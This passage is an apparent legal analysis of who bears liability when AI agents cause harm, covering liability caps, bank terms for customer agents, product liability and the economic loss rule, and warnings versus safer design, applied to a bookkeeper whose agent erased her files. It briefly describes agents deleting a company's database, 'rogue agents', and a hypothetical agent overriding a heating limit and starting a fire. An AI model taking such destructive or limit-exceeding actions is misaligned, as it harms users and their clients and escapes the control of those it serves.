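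If Article 2 does not apply, the customer also loses the implied warranties in that article. Ordinary contract law implies fewer promises about quality in a service contract, often only a promise of reasonable care, so the provider has less to disclaim.

### Injuries to people

The law is strictest about disclaimers of liability for physical injury. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes summaries of the law, called Restatements, that courts often follow. Under section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" against sellers of new products for harm to persons.

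Courts refuse to enforce limits on liability for a consumer's injuries because an ordinary buyer has neither the information nor the bargaining power to agree to them fairly. If an agent running a home heating system caused a fire that burned the homeowner, a $120 liability cap would not reduce her claim for the burns.

Section 18 has two large gaps, however. It protects only "otherwise valid" product liability claims, so the injured person must first show that the agent is a product and that it was defective. It also covers only "harm to persons", not property damage or purely financial loss, which are the harms that agents working with files, messages and money mostly cause. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by banning certain waivers in AI companies' terms.

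### Why courts enforce caps between businesses

Courts usually enforce liability caps and disclaimers between businesses when the loss is financial. *Mortenson* is closer to the norm than *A & M Produce*, which is an exception. Business customers have few ways around their contracts because the economic loss rule generally bars product liability claims for purely financial loss. Barry reports that the major AI companies typically cap their liability to business customers at the preceding 12 months' fees.

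The best reason to enforce liability caps is that the customer knows what it stands to lose. A provider charges a florist and a hospital the same monthly price without knowing that one outage would cost the hospital a thousand times more. If the provider had to cover every customer's losses in full, it would have to raise everyone's price, and the florist would pay for the hospital's risk. With a cap, the hospital can insure its own risk and keep backups, which often cost little compared with the value of the data they protect.

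The argument about price depends on how many customers suffer losses at once. To use invented figures, if one customer in 10,000 loses $42,000 each year, full cover would add $4.20 a year to each subscription, which hardly anyone would notice. But if a million people use the agent and one bad update wipes the files of 1 percent of them, the provider would owe $420 million at once. Providers have more reason to fear the bad update than the occasional deletion. A cap set at several times the yearly fee would address much of that concern and still let small customers recover far more than $120.

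A good objection is that a cap, though it encourages the customer to keep backups, weakens the provider's incentive to build safeguards that only the provider can build, such as a delay before permanent deletion. Railway added that delay to its programming interface only after PocketOS lost its database. The risk of a bad reputation can restore some of that incentive, and so can customers with enough bargaining power. Khater suggests that these customers negotiate for an accuracy warranty, partial cover for losses from serious errors, and disclosure of known problems. He thinks large financial institutions could get all three, though Barry reports that most do not use their bargaining power.

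Anthropic does not seem to expect its contracts to stop every claim. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market debut that it could face claims from customers and users over rogue agents, and that the legal framework was uncertain. It also acknowledged that "these autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm". The warning is not an admission that the terms are weak, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in such documents in case shareholders sue over one that was left out. Still, Anthropic would have had less to warn investors about if it were sure that its liability cap would hold against everyone.

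### Banks and their customers' agents

Some consumer rights are beyond the reach of any contract. Banks' new terms for AI agents may conflict with one of these rights.

In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party agents to its online banking agreement. It cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent her login, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorized by her, even actions that contradict her instructions. If the login leaks from the agent to somebody else, Citi will treat that person's actions as authorized too. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi disclaims any duty to investigate. PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms, and Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

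Banks have a reasonable case because they did not choose the agent, cannot test it, and receive a correct password. They also have a commercial motive. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that American banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorize, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

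The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their accounts electronically. Backbase's *AI in banking* puts the limit at $50 for a customer who reports within two days, rising toward unlimited liability the longer she waits. The protection covers only "unauthorized" transfers, which the U.S. Code defines as those started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

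That exclusion is a problem for anyone who shares a login with an agent. In Backbase's interview, a policy official at the Consumer Bankers Association compares sharing a login to giving a friend your card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the bank does not have to refund you.

Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* notes that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exclusion. But the customer may lose either way if the agent itself gets a payment wrong. If the agent is a person, the exclusion applies because she gave it access. If it is only a tool, the bank will argue that she, not another person, started the transfer. Her best protection is to tell the bank, as soon as she notices a problem, to stop honoring the agent's transfers.

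A leaked login is different because a thief who steals the password from the agent's provider is plainly another person, has no authority, and did not get the password from the consumer. The official commentary on the Act's regulations also bars banks from increasing a consumer's liability because she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her card. So if a thief took $5,000 from a personal account and the consumer reported it the next day, she should lose at most $50, not the full $5,000 she would lose under Citi's wording.

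According to the U.S. Code's *Waiver of rights* (2024), no agreement with a consumer may waive a right that the Act gives her. Citi makes customers responsible for an agent's errors "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but its sentence about leaked logins contains no such exception. That sentence looks unenforceable against a consumer's theft claim. The refusal to investigate also looks unenforceable, because the Act requires banks to investigate unauthorized transfers that consumers report in time. Citi could reply that it is only describing which transfers count as authorized, but if banks could redefine "authorized" by contract, they could escape the Act altogether.

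No court appears to have ruled on these terms yet. Lawyers told Law360 they expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair to customers.

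### What the bookkeeper could recover

The bookkeeper's best argument about the contract itself is that its terms, especially the indemnity, are unconscionable. A judge could easily find it too one-sided to make her cover unlimited claims arising from software she cannot inspect while capping the provider's own liability. Without the indemnity, she would owe the client's $30,000 only if the client sued her directly and won.

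A court is more likely to enforce the cap. The provider will argue that the cap kept the price low and that she could have copied her ledgers to a cheap external drive. If the court struck down both the cap and the exclusion of damages, she would have an ordinary claim for negligence or a broken promise.

*Tunkl* probably would not help her, because sorting files is not a necessity. If the provider had ignored earlier reports of the same kind of deletion, she could argue gross negligence to recover more than the cap allows. The provider would have those reports, and she may have less power to demand them in arbitration than in court.

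Sales law is of little help to her. A court may decide that she bought a service, which would put the deal outside Article 2. Even if it treated the agent as goods, section 2-719's presumption would not apply, because losing the ledgers and the client's records is a commercial loss, and losing the photographs, though personal, is not a bodily injury. Section 18 of the Restatement does not cover the photographs for the same reason.

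The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not apply to deleted files. It would not help her even if the agent had sent $12,000 from her business account to the wrong person, because the Act covers only accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Citi's agent terms, however, expressly cover sole proprietors like her.

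## Whether product liability law covers harm done by an AI agent

So far, the bookkeeper has had to get around her contract to recover more than $120. Product liability does not depend on a contract. A seller is liable to anyone its defective product injures, including a bystander who never accepted the seller's terms. Under section 18 of the Restatement, those terms cannot limit even a customer's claim for physical injury. If this law covers AI agents, disclaimers protect their sellers much less.

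A claimant has to show that the agent is a product and that it injured someone or damaged property. A loss of money alone is not enough. Some judges have become more willing to treat AI software as a product. The harm requirement gets less attention, but more claims will probably fail because of it, since the harm agents do is mostly lost data and money.

### Product, service or speech

Under section 19 of the same Restatement, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if the way they are distributed and used is similar enough to that of tangible property. Services do not qualify. An agent has no physical form, so the claimant has to argue that it is more like electricity than like the work of a hired assistant.

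Several facts support the providers' view that an AI agent is a service rather than a product. The customer pays by the month, the model runs in the provider's data center, and the provider can change it without shipping anything. The agent also does work that people used to do. If a human assistant shreds the wrong file, the client can sue for negligence but not under product liability law.

That comparison is less convincing given why sellers of products are liable without proof of carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) lists some reasons from the Restatement's commentary. The maker invited people to buy, can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, and has more bargaining power, while a buyer would struggle to trace the harm to a defect. These reasons all apply to a company that sells the same software to millions of people,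 but hardly any apply to an assistant with five clients. New York courts also consider who controls the design and who is better able to know of dangers and warn about them, which for most agents is the provider.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* raises the practical difficulty that an AI system can change after its release and can involve several companies. In the PocketOS deletion, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway's interface erased the volume without requiring confirmation. Later changes and multiple suppliers make a defect harder to prove, but they are a weak reason to say that there was no product, since cars also receive software updates and contain other companies' parts.

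Providers can also argue that an agent's output is speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two mushroom hunters who relied on an encyclopedia in 1988 and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court said that aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, were different, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be too. A federal judge in New Jersey was less open to claims about software in 2019, when a mother sued over a nine-factor score that judges used to decide whom to release before trial. Henson reports that the judge treated the score as speech because it gave information and guidance.

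The speech argument is strongest when a person reads something and acts on it. It is weak for an agent that deletes a folder, because the deletion does not communicate an idea to anyone. If the provider sold the agent to carry out commands, a judge would probably not accept the defense that the model only wrote the text of a command and the customer's computer did the deleting.

### *Garcia* and the cases since

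The leading ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following a long attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue, holding that the app was a product for claims that arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design faults included failing to check users' ages and giving users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

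The judge relied partly on a case in which a Florida trial court had treated the ride company Lyft's app as a product. The plaintiff in that case claimed that the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the chatbot company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

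*Garcia* helps people harmed by agents because their complaints are often about the software's design rather than any idea the agent expressed. A user may object, for example, that the software had no undo function or that it could reach files it did not need.

But the ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

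The 2026 cases have not settled the question. In February, an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of California suits against OpenAI, put challenges to the complaints on hold. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but he was deciding only whether to wait for the state courts. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's argument that the claims about its Gemini chatbot target output, and that rules for tangible products do not apply to output. OpenAI made a broader argument in October, telling a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

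Social media cases have had mixed results. In July 2025, a New York appeals court dismissed claims that YouTube's and Reddit's algorithms had radicalized a mass shooter. It relied mainly on Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* argues that this defense is weaker for AI companies because their models generate the output themselves. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But that verdict was for negligence, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat such features as products, which suggests that the question is still unsettled there.

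A claimant who was physically injured and blames the AI system's design has a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, though the result may depend on the state and the judge. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot or an AI agent is a product. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

### Why lost money is not enough

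Even if agents are products, the economic loss rule may bar a product liability claim by someone who has lost only money. The usual starting point is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had failed but damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court ruled out both strict liability and negligence claims when the only injury is economic loss. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by the UNC School of Government, that a buyer in this position has received "insufficient product value", which is a complaint for contract law. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule.

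There are two reasons for the rule. A buyer and a seller can agree in advance who bears the risk that a product doesn't work, and set the price accordingly. Financial losses also spread much further than physical ones. If a failed server stops a shop from trading for a day, the shop's suppliers and staff may lose money, as may the café where the staff buy lunch. A seller could not estimate its liability to all of them.

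Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Economic Loss Doctrine Chart* (2018) uses a defective heater to illustrate the difference between property damage and economic loss. If the heater starts a fire that destroys a store and its stock, the owner has suffered property damage. If it only makes the store so uncomfortable that customers stay away, the lost profits are economic loss.

Many of an agent's mistakes cause only financial loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The eggs were fine, but the customer paid too much. A payment to the wrong account or a nonrefundable flight on the wrong date is also a purely financial loss, however large the sum.

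The rule has exceptions. Under section 21 of the Restatement, a claimant can recover financial losses that result from her own injury or from damage to her property other than the defective product. If the product breaks her arm, for example, she can claim lost wages. Many states also allow some fraud claims, which could help a claimant if a provider lied about a safeguard.

Outsiders find it especially hard to recover purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS would face the same objection if they sued over lost bookings. They would have a better argument if some of the deleted records were their own property.

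### Is a deleted file "other property"?

Someone whose agent deletes her files has the best chance of recovering under the exception for other property. In *Gunkel v. Renovations, Inc.* (2005), the Indiana Supreme Court held that property a buyer acquires separately from the defective item counts as other property. The bookkeeper created her ledgers herself, so they would seem to qualify.

But courts that have considered data lost when hard drives and servers failed have held that the data is not "other property." They have left the customer with a contract claim, partly to keep computer equipment affordable.

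A failed hard drive loses what the customer stored on it, but the bookkeeper's agent erased data on a separate, working computer. That is more like the heater burning the stock, so she would have a good argument that the hard drive cases do not apply.

The provider could cite *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), in which dairy farmers claimed that a faulty milking system had harmed their cows. Although the cows were separate from the equipment, the Michigan Supreme Court limited the farmers to remedies under sales law, because commercial buyers of a milking system would expect a malfunction to harm the herd. Damage to files is just as foreseeable when a business buys an agent to sort them. Not every state follows this approach, and it makes less sense for a consumer who has never negotiated a contract for equipment.

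Another problem is that data is intangible. Judges have disagreed about this in insurance disputes, although those cases concern the wording of policies and not product liability. SCL's *Data as a Form of Property in Commercial Contracts* describes a case in which a company lost a computer tape and the data on it. The court treated the two together as tangible property but suggested that the data alone might not qualify. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that a power cut had caused physical damage by wiping programming from a company's computers. But in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. It compared losing data to forgetting a lock's combination, which makes the lock useless without damaging it.

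New York's highest court has been more generous in another area of law. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company took back a computer system it had leased to Thyroff, one of its insurance agents, and cut him off from his customer records and personal emails. The court held that he could sue for the electronic records as he could have sued for paper ones. Treating records as property when someone takes them but not when a defective program destroys them would be odd. But *Thyroff* was about deliberate taking, and no court has to extend it to product liability.

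Under current law, a business that loses only data will probably fail on this point in most states, while a consumer has a somewhat better chance. Even if a court accepted the data as property, it would still have to consider the liability cap, because section 18 protects only claims for harm to persons. The European Union's new product liability rules expressly cover software and some destroyed data.

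### Negligence

A negligence claim avoids the argument over what counts as a product. In a defense lawyer's survey of state law, claims against website operators had largely failed under strict liability but had some success in negligence (Bexis, 2023). The claimant has to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

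The provider will often struggle to deny that it could foresee the harm. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An agent's provider could hardly argue the same about mistaken deletions if it warns users on screen that the agent makes mistakes and tells them to review commands, because the warning shows that it knew about the risk.

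Carelessness is harder to prove. The bookkeeper would need to show what a reasonably careful provider would have done, for example by pointing to a competitor that moves deleted files to a recoverable folder. She would also have to show that the safeguard would have saved her files. A 48-hour recovery period would not have helped if she noticed the deletion a week later.

A negligence claim does not generally avoid the economic loss rule either. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software* lists damage to a person or property as a requirement. Courts make exceptions for some professionals. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), for example, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against an accounting firm that had helped a client choose an unsuitable computer system. But software companies seldom count as professionals for this purpose.

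Florida is an exception. In 2013 its supreme court confined the economic loss rule to product liability, so a claimant there might be better off if the agent were classed as a service. But if the customer had accepted the provider's terms, the liability cap in those terms would normally still apply to an ordinary negligence claim.

### Deleted ledgers and burned ones

The bookkeeper's $12,000 ledger claim is weak under product liability. A judge might follow *Garcia* and treat the agent as a product, since the complaint is about the missing recovery folder. But she used the agent for business, and the judge could easily decide that losing business data is an economic loss. That would defeat her product liability claim and, in most states, a negligence claim too.

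The $30,000 is the client's loss, and the bookkeeper loses money only if she has to compensate the client, so a judge would probably see her own claim for it as purely financial. The client has a better argument because it owned the records and never accepted the cap. It would still have to persuade the court that electronic records count as property and, in a negligence claim, that the provider owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with.

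Her photographs are the easiest files to describe as other property, because they were personal and had nothing to do with a commercial bargain. But a court may award little for their loss, because judges usually award the market value or replacement cost of lost property, and seldom much for sentimental value. Family holiday pictures have little market value, and hers can't be replaced because the originals no longer exist.

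Suppose instead that she let the agent control her heating, and it overrode a temperature limit and started a fire. The fire burned her arm, leaving her with $25,000 in medical bills, and destroyed the computer that held her ledgers. She would still have to show that the agent was a product, which would be easier if it came built into the heating system. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) notes that the requirements of causation and a feasible safer design also limit such claims. But neither the economic loss rule nor the cap would normally bar her claim for the burn.

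Even the ledger part of the claim would be stronger after a fire, because the cost of rebuilding the ledgers would follow from the destruction of the computer, which was tangible property separate from the heating system. The provider could still invoke the cap for that part, but would find it much harder to call the $12,000 a purely economic loss.

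## Whether a warning can excuse an unsafe design

Suppose the bookkeeper gets to argue that the agent should have kept recoverable copies of her files. The provider will respond that a notice on her screen told her to review commands before running them, and that she might have lost nothing if she had. In the 1960s that argument could have ended her design claim. Most courts today would let the claim continue if she could identify a safer design that the provider could reasonably have used.

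### How the rule changed

In 1965 the American Law Institute published section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which made sellers liable for harm from unreasonably dangerous products. Under comment j, an official note to that section, a seller who gave a warning could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe if the user followed its warning was not defective. Hanson and Kysar (1999) explain that courts took this to mean they should not examine the design separately if the warning was adequate. Under that reading, a manufacturer could print a warning label instead of paying for a safety guard.

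Leslie Uloth, a town laborer in Massachusetts, lost his foot in 1970 to the packing blade of a trash truck. He heard the engine get louder, thought the truck was about to move, jumped onto its rear step and lost his balance. The jury found the makers negligent in their design but not in their warnings. They appealed, arguing that they could not be negligent in their design if the danger was obvious or the warning adequate.

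The state's highest court disagreed in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978). Justice Abrams wrote that a warning does not prevent injuries caused by instinct, forgetfulness or a moment's inattention, and that safety devices exist largely to guard against these. Under the ruling, a jury should hear the case if the injured person can show an available design change that would reduce the risk without undue cost or interference with the machine's work. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, was still citing the case in 2026. Uloth won on negligence, so the reasoning could apply to an AI agent even if a court treated the agent as a service rather than a product.

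The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 took the same approach. Under section 2, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under comment l, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", so a seller must adopt a safer design where one is reasonably possible instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article about the two comments, calls the conflict between them obvious.

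*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how much difference comment l can make. A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tire warning never to do so, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court held that the label did not defeat his design claim, because a safer tire was possible. *Fixing Failure to Warn* (Twerski and Henderson, 2015) cites the case in support of comment l, which Twerski and Henderson helped write as the new Restatement's reporters.

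Wilson Hood had less success. In 1995 he bought a miter saw with guards around the blade and at least seven warnings, on the saw and in its manual, against using it without them. The next day he unscrewed the guards to cut a thick piece of wood and then kept working without them. About twenty minutes later the blade flew off, cutting off part of his thumb and gashing his leg. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (1999), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected his claims under Maryland law. Wilkinson accepted that everyone's attention lapses and that a label warning against carelessness does not relieve a manufacturer of its duty to design reasonable safeguards, but Hood had deliberately removed the safeguards provided.

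These decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because Uloth's truck lacked a safety device and he slipped, while Hood's saw had one and he took it off. *In Compliance*, a trade magazine for engineers, similarly advises manufacturers that they can rely on an adequate warning, even though some users will ignore it, but only after making the design as safe as they reasonably can. Some judges are more generous to claimants than Wilkinson was. In another case about a miter saw used without its guard, the federal district court in New Hampshire refused to rule for the defendants before trial.

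### What makes a warning adequate

A claimant who cannot show a safer design may still argue that the warning was inadequate. Courts consider its content, how noticeable it was, when the user saw it and whether she could act on it.

Hood complained that no label mentioned the blade flying off. Wilkinson held that Ryobi did not have to describe every possible accident, partly because long labels become too tedious and technical to read. Motley (2018), a communication expert who testifies in such cases, is stricter in *Evaluating the adequacy of warnings* and thinks a warning should give both the consequence and the reason. Hood's own mistake supports Motley's view, because Hood had read the manual and most of the labels but thought the guards were only there to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade.

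The Massachusetts Appeals Court held in *Wolfe v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978) that a warning must also be forceful enough for the danger. The court left a jury to decide whether a manual and a rating plate had made an ordinary truck buyer understand that carrying a camper could lead to a blowout and a serious accident. By that standard, "This agent can make mistakes" is weak, because it applies equally to a misspelled name and an erased disk.

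In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the Second Circuit added that users may need to be told about a safer way to do the job. Luis Liriano was 17, had recently immigrated, and had worked at a New York meat business for a week when a grinder caught his hand. The grinder had come with a guard, but someone removed it while the employer had the machine, which defeated his design claim. Hobart, the manufacturer, argued that he needed no warning because everybody knows that meat grinders are dangerous.

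The judges compared two road signs. A driver who can see a mountain learns little from a "Steep Grade" sign, but she may not know about a flatter road until a sign directs her to it. Similarly, a worker who knows that a grinder can crush his hand may not know that a guard exists and that he can ask for it. The jury could therefore find that Hobart should have told Liriano this. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a notice such as "Turn on snapshots before you let the agent delete files", which gives the user a precaution to take. However, the jury put only 5 percent of the defendants' share of the responsibility on Hobart and 95 percent on the employer, and a second trial assigned a third of the fault to Liriano.

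The right time for a warning depends on its purpose. In *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Viscusi (1996) explains that warnings can help people decide whether to buy a product and can prompt them to take care while using it. A clause in the provider's terms might help with the purchase if the customer read it, but it will not remind her to check a command six months later. A permission prompt just before a deletion is much better timed for that. A permanent line at the bottom of the screen is a poor reminder because it looks the same whether the agent is renaming a file or erasing a drive.

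The user must also be able to follow the instruction. Viscusi gives the example of a drain opener labeled with an instruction to wear rubber gloves, which almost anyone can do. Judging whether a line of code will erase the wrong folder takes technical skills, and many people buy an agent so that they won't need them.

Twerski and Henderson explain that a warning claim fails if the danger is obvious, because the danger itself alerts the user, but a design claim can still succeed. A provider who argues that everybody knows AI makes mistakes may therefore weaken the bookkeeper's warning claim without weakening her design claim much. Even on the warning claim, she could reply that a user may know that an agent makes mistakes without knowing that one command can erase the backups too, as happened at PocketOS.

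### Proving that a better warning would have helped

A plaintiff who claims that a warning was inadequate must also show that an adequate one would have prevented the harm. But she never received an adequate warning, so nobody can observe how she would have responded to one. Many courts therefore apply a *heeding presumption*, under which they assume she would have followed an adequate warning unless the seller produces evidence that she would not have.

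Supporters of the presumption argue from comment j that if a seller can assume users follow warnings, an injured user should benefit from the same assumption. Bexis calls this a false equivalence because people disregard adequate warnings all the time. He lists North Carolina and Wisconsin among the states whose law is better for defendants.

In *Liriano*, Hobart argued that nothing showed that a label would have made Liriano refuse to use the grinder, or made his employer put the guard back. The objection was reasonable, since a teenager in his first week is unlikely to refuse his boss's instructions. The court answered that missing warnings tend to cause this kind of injury, so Hobart had to produce evidence that its failure to warn had made no difference. Bowbeer and Killoran's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* criticizes the court for shifting that burden. But Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit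 Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) describes a later claim that the court rejected because nothing suggested that a missing warning had caused the worker's injury.

Claimants often defeat the presumption with their own testimony. Bloomberg (2012) lists cases in which courts set it aside because the injured person admitted not reading the label. One claimant had not read the label on any cleaning product in three years at work. The bookkeeper would have a similar problem if she testified that she never looked at the notices on her screen. She might reply that a more prominent notice would have caught her attention. Her design claim avoids the problem, because a recoverable folder protects even users who don't read the notices.

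In most states, design claims carry a heavier burden of proof than warning claims. Twerski and Henderson explain that the claimant must usually identify a specific alternative design that was available when the company distributed the product, and show that it would have reduced or prevented her harm. They now think courts should be equally strict about warnings and make claimants state exactly what the better warning would have said.

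### Latin's argument and the replies to it

Hanson and Kysar summarize a 1994 article in which the law professor Howard Latin attacked comment j's assumptions about people. He thought it treated each user as a "Rational Risk Calculator" who reads a warning, works out the danger and chooses accordingly. Latin thought that real users make mistakes, lose concentration and do not reread a warning each time they use the product. After many safe uses they expect the next one to be safe too, and advertising strengthens that impression. Even people who know about a danger tend to blame accidents on others' poor judgment and trust themselves to do better. Latin accepted that some biases make people exaggerate risks, but concluded that consumers underestimate most product risks most of the time. He therefore wanted courts to stop excusing poor designs because of good warnings.

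Latin was writing about ordinary consumer goods, but his argument seems to fit AI agents well. The bookkeeper's agent had sorted her files for six months without trouble, and its provider advertised that it could work alone.

Viscusi agrees that many people do not read warnings and that some who do are overconfident. But he objects that Latin treats every human weakness as if it made warnings useless. He thinks courts should ask how much each weakness matters for a particular warning. The maker of a drain opener cannot see whether a customer is wearing gloves, so a label may be the only way to influence what she does. Viscusi also thinks that people often exaggerate small risks and that companies already warn too much, because they can be liable only for warning too little. Unnecessary warnings make people pay less attention to the important ones.

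Both sides can draw on the evidence about household bleach. According to Hanson and Kysar, Viscusi cites an experiment as a sign that warnings can work. Only 16 percent of people who saw no warning knew not to mix bleach with toilet bowl cleaner, compared with 23 percent of those who saw the warning on Clorox, a national brand. The best result in the experiment was 33 percent. Hanson and Kysar point out that more than three quarters of the people who saw Clorox's warning still did not know not to mix the two.

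*Product-Related Risk and Cognitive Biases* (Henderson and Rachlinski, 2000) argues against making manufacturers pay for all the harm their products cause. It argues that consumers control how they use products and can often prevent accidents better than the manufacturer, so full compensation would weaken their reasons to be careful. Comment l is narrower than that proposal. It applies only where a safer design was reasonable, and a jury can still reduce the damages if the user was careless. Viscusi himself accepts that warnings are not enough for some products, such as three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles, which the industry agreed to stop selling.

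Whether users can prevent harm more easily than the provider depends on the precaution. Users can easily keep backups, but they cannot easily add a delay to the agent's delete command. Unlike the maker of a drain opener, who cannot put gloves on its customers, an agent's provider can add the delay for every user at once.

### Comparing the cost of a notice with the cost of a safeguard

Most courts use some form of the *risk-utility test* to decide whether a design is defective. The test compares the harm that a safer design would prevent with its added expense and any loss of usefulness. The Eighth Circuit, applying Minnesota law, balances the likelihood and gravity of harm against "the burden of the precaution which would be effective to avoid the harm". Some states also ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

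Suppose an agent has one million users, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of losing files that cost $12,000 to rebuild. That means about 100 losses a year, costing $1.2 million. A notice telling users to review commands prevents 5 percent of them and saves $60,000. Automatic snapshots, which save a copy of the files before the agent changes them, prevent 90 percent and save $1.08 million. The snapshots cost $300,000 a year, or 30 cents a user, so they save $780,000 more than they cost.

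Snapshots would still be worth their cost if the court counted only what they add to the notice, as the provider may argue it should because it already shows the notice. With the notice in place, 95 losses remain, totaling $1.14 million. If snapshots prevented 90 percent of those, they would save about $1.03 million, more than three times their $300,000 cost. The notice would have to prevent about 72 percent of all losses before snapshots saved less than they cost.

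The notice may also cost more than it appears to, because reviewing commands takes users time. If every user spent ten minutes a year on this, at $18 an hour, their time would be worth $3 million, more than double the losses from deletions. If only one user in 20 followed the instruction, those users would still spend $150,000 worth of time to prevent $60,000 in losses. The provider does not pay for that time, so it has little reason to count it when choosing between a notice and a safeguard.

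In a real case the two sides would dispute all of these figures. Snapshots would cost more for users with large video files, and some users would object to keeping copies of private documents they wanted to erase. The provider would also argue that the deletions were extremely rare. Wilkinson gave weight to a similar point in *Hood*, where the claimant could find only one comparable accident, from about fifteen years earlier, among thousands of saws. If the other figures stayed the same, snapshots would not be worth their cost at a yearly risk below 1 in 36,000. The provider probably has the best evidence of the true rate in its own logs and support requests.

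### Applying the rules to "review before running"

This instruction is a much weaker warning than the one Hood ignored. "Never operate the saw without its guards" forbids one easily recognized act, while a user told to "review commands before running them" must repeatedly exercise expert judgment without being told what to look for. Wilkinson distinguished Hood's case from *Klein v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1992), in which a Maryland appeals court held that "never leave tool running unattended" and similar instructions for another saw were too vague to excuse the missing blade guards. A judge could easily decide the same about an instruction to supervise an agent.

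The instruction might not protect a provider even under comment j, which covered only products that were safe if the user followed the warning. A bookkeeper who cannot tell a harmless command from a dangerous one could read every command, as instructed, and still lose her files. The instruction would protect a provider better against a claim by a professional programmer who approved a command she clearly understood.

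Riedl and Desai explain that nobody can list in advance everything an agent should not do. That helps a provider accused of failing to prevent every mistake, but a claimant only has to show that the provider had a reasonable way to make the agent's mistakes less damaging.

Her most promising suggestion is an undo function, such as snapshots or a recoverable folder. It would work even if she never looked at the screen, and it would not change what the agent can do with ordinary files. However, it could not reverse a payment or recall an email that had already gone out.

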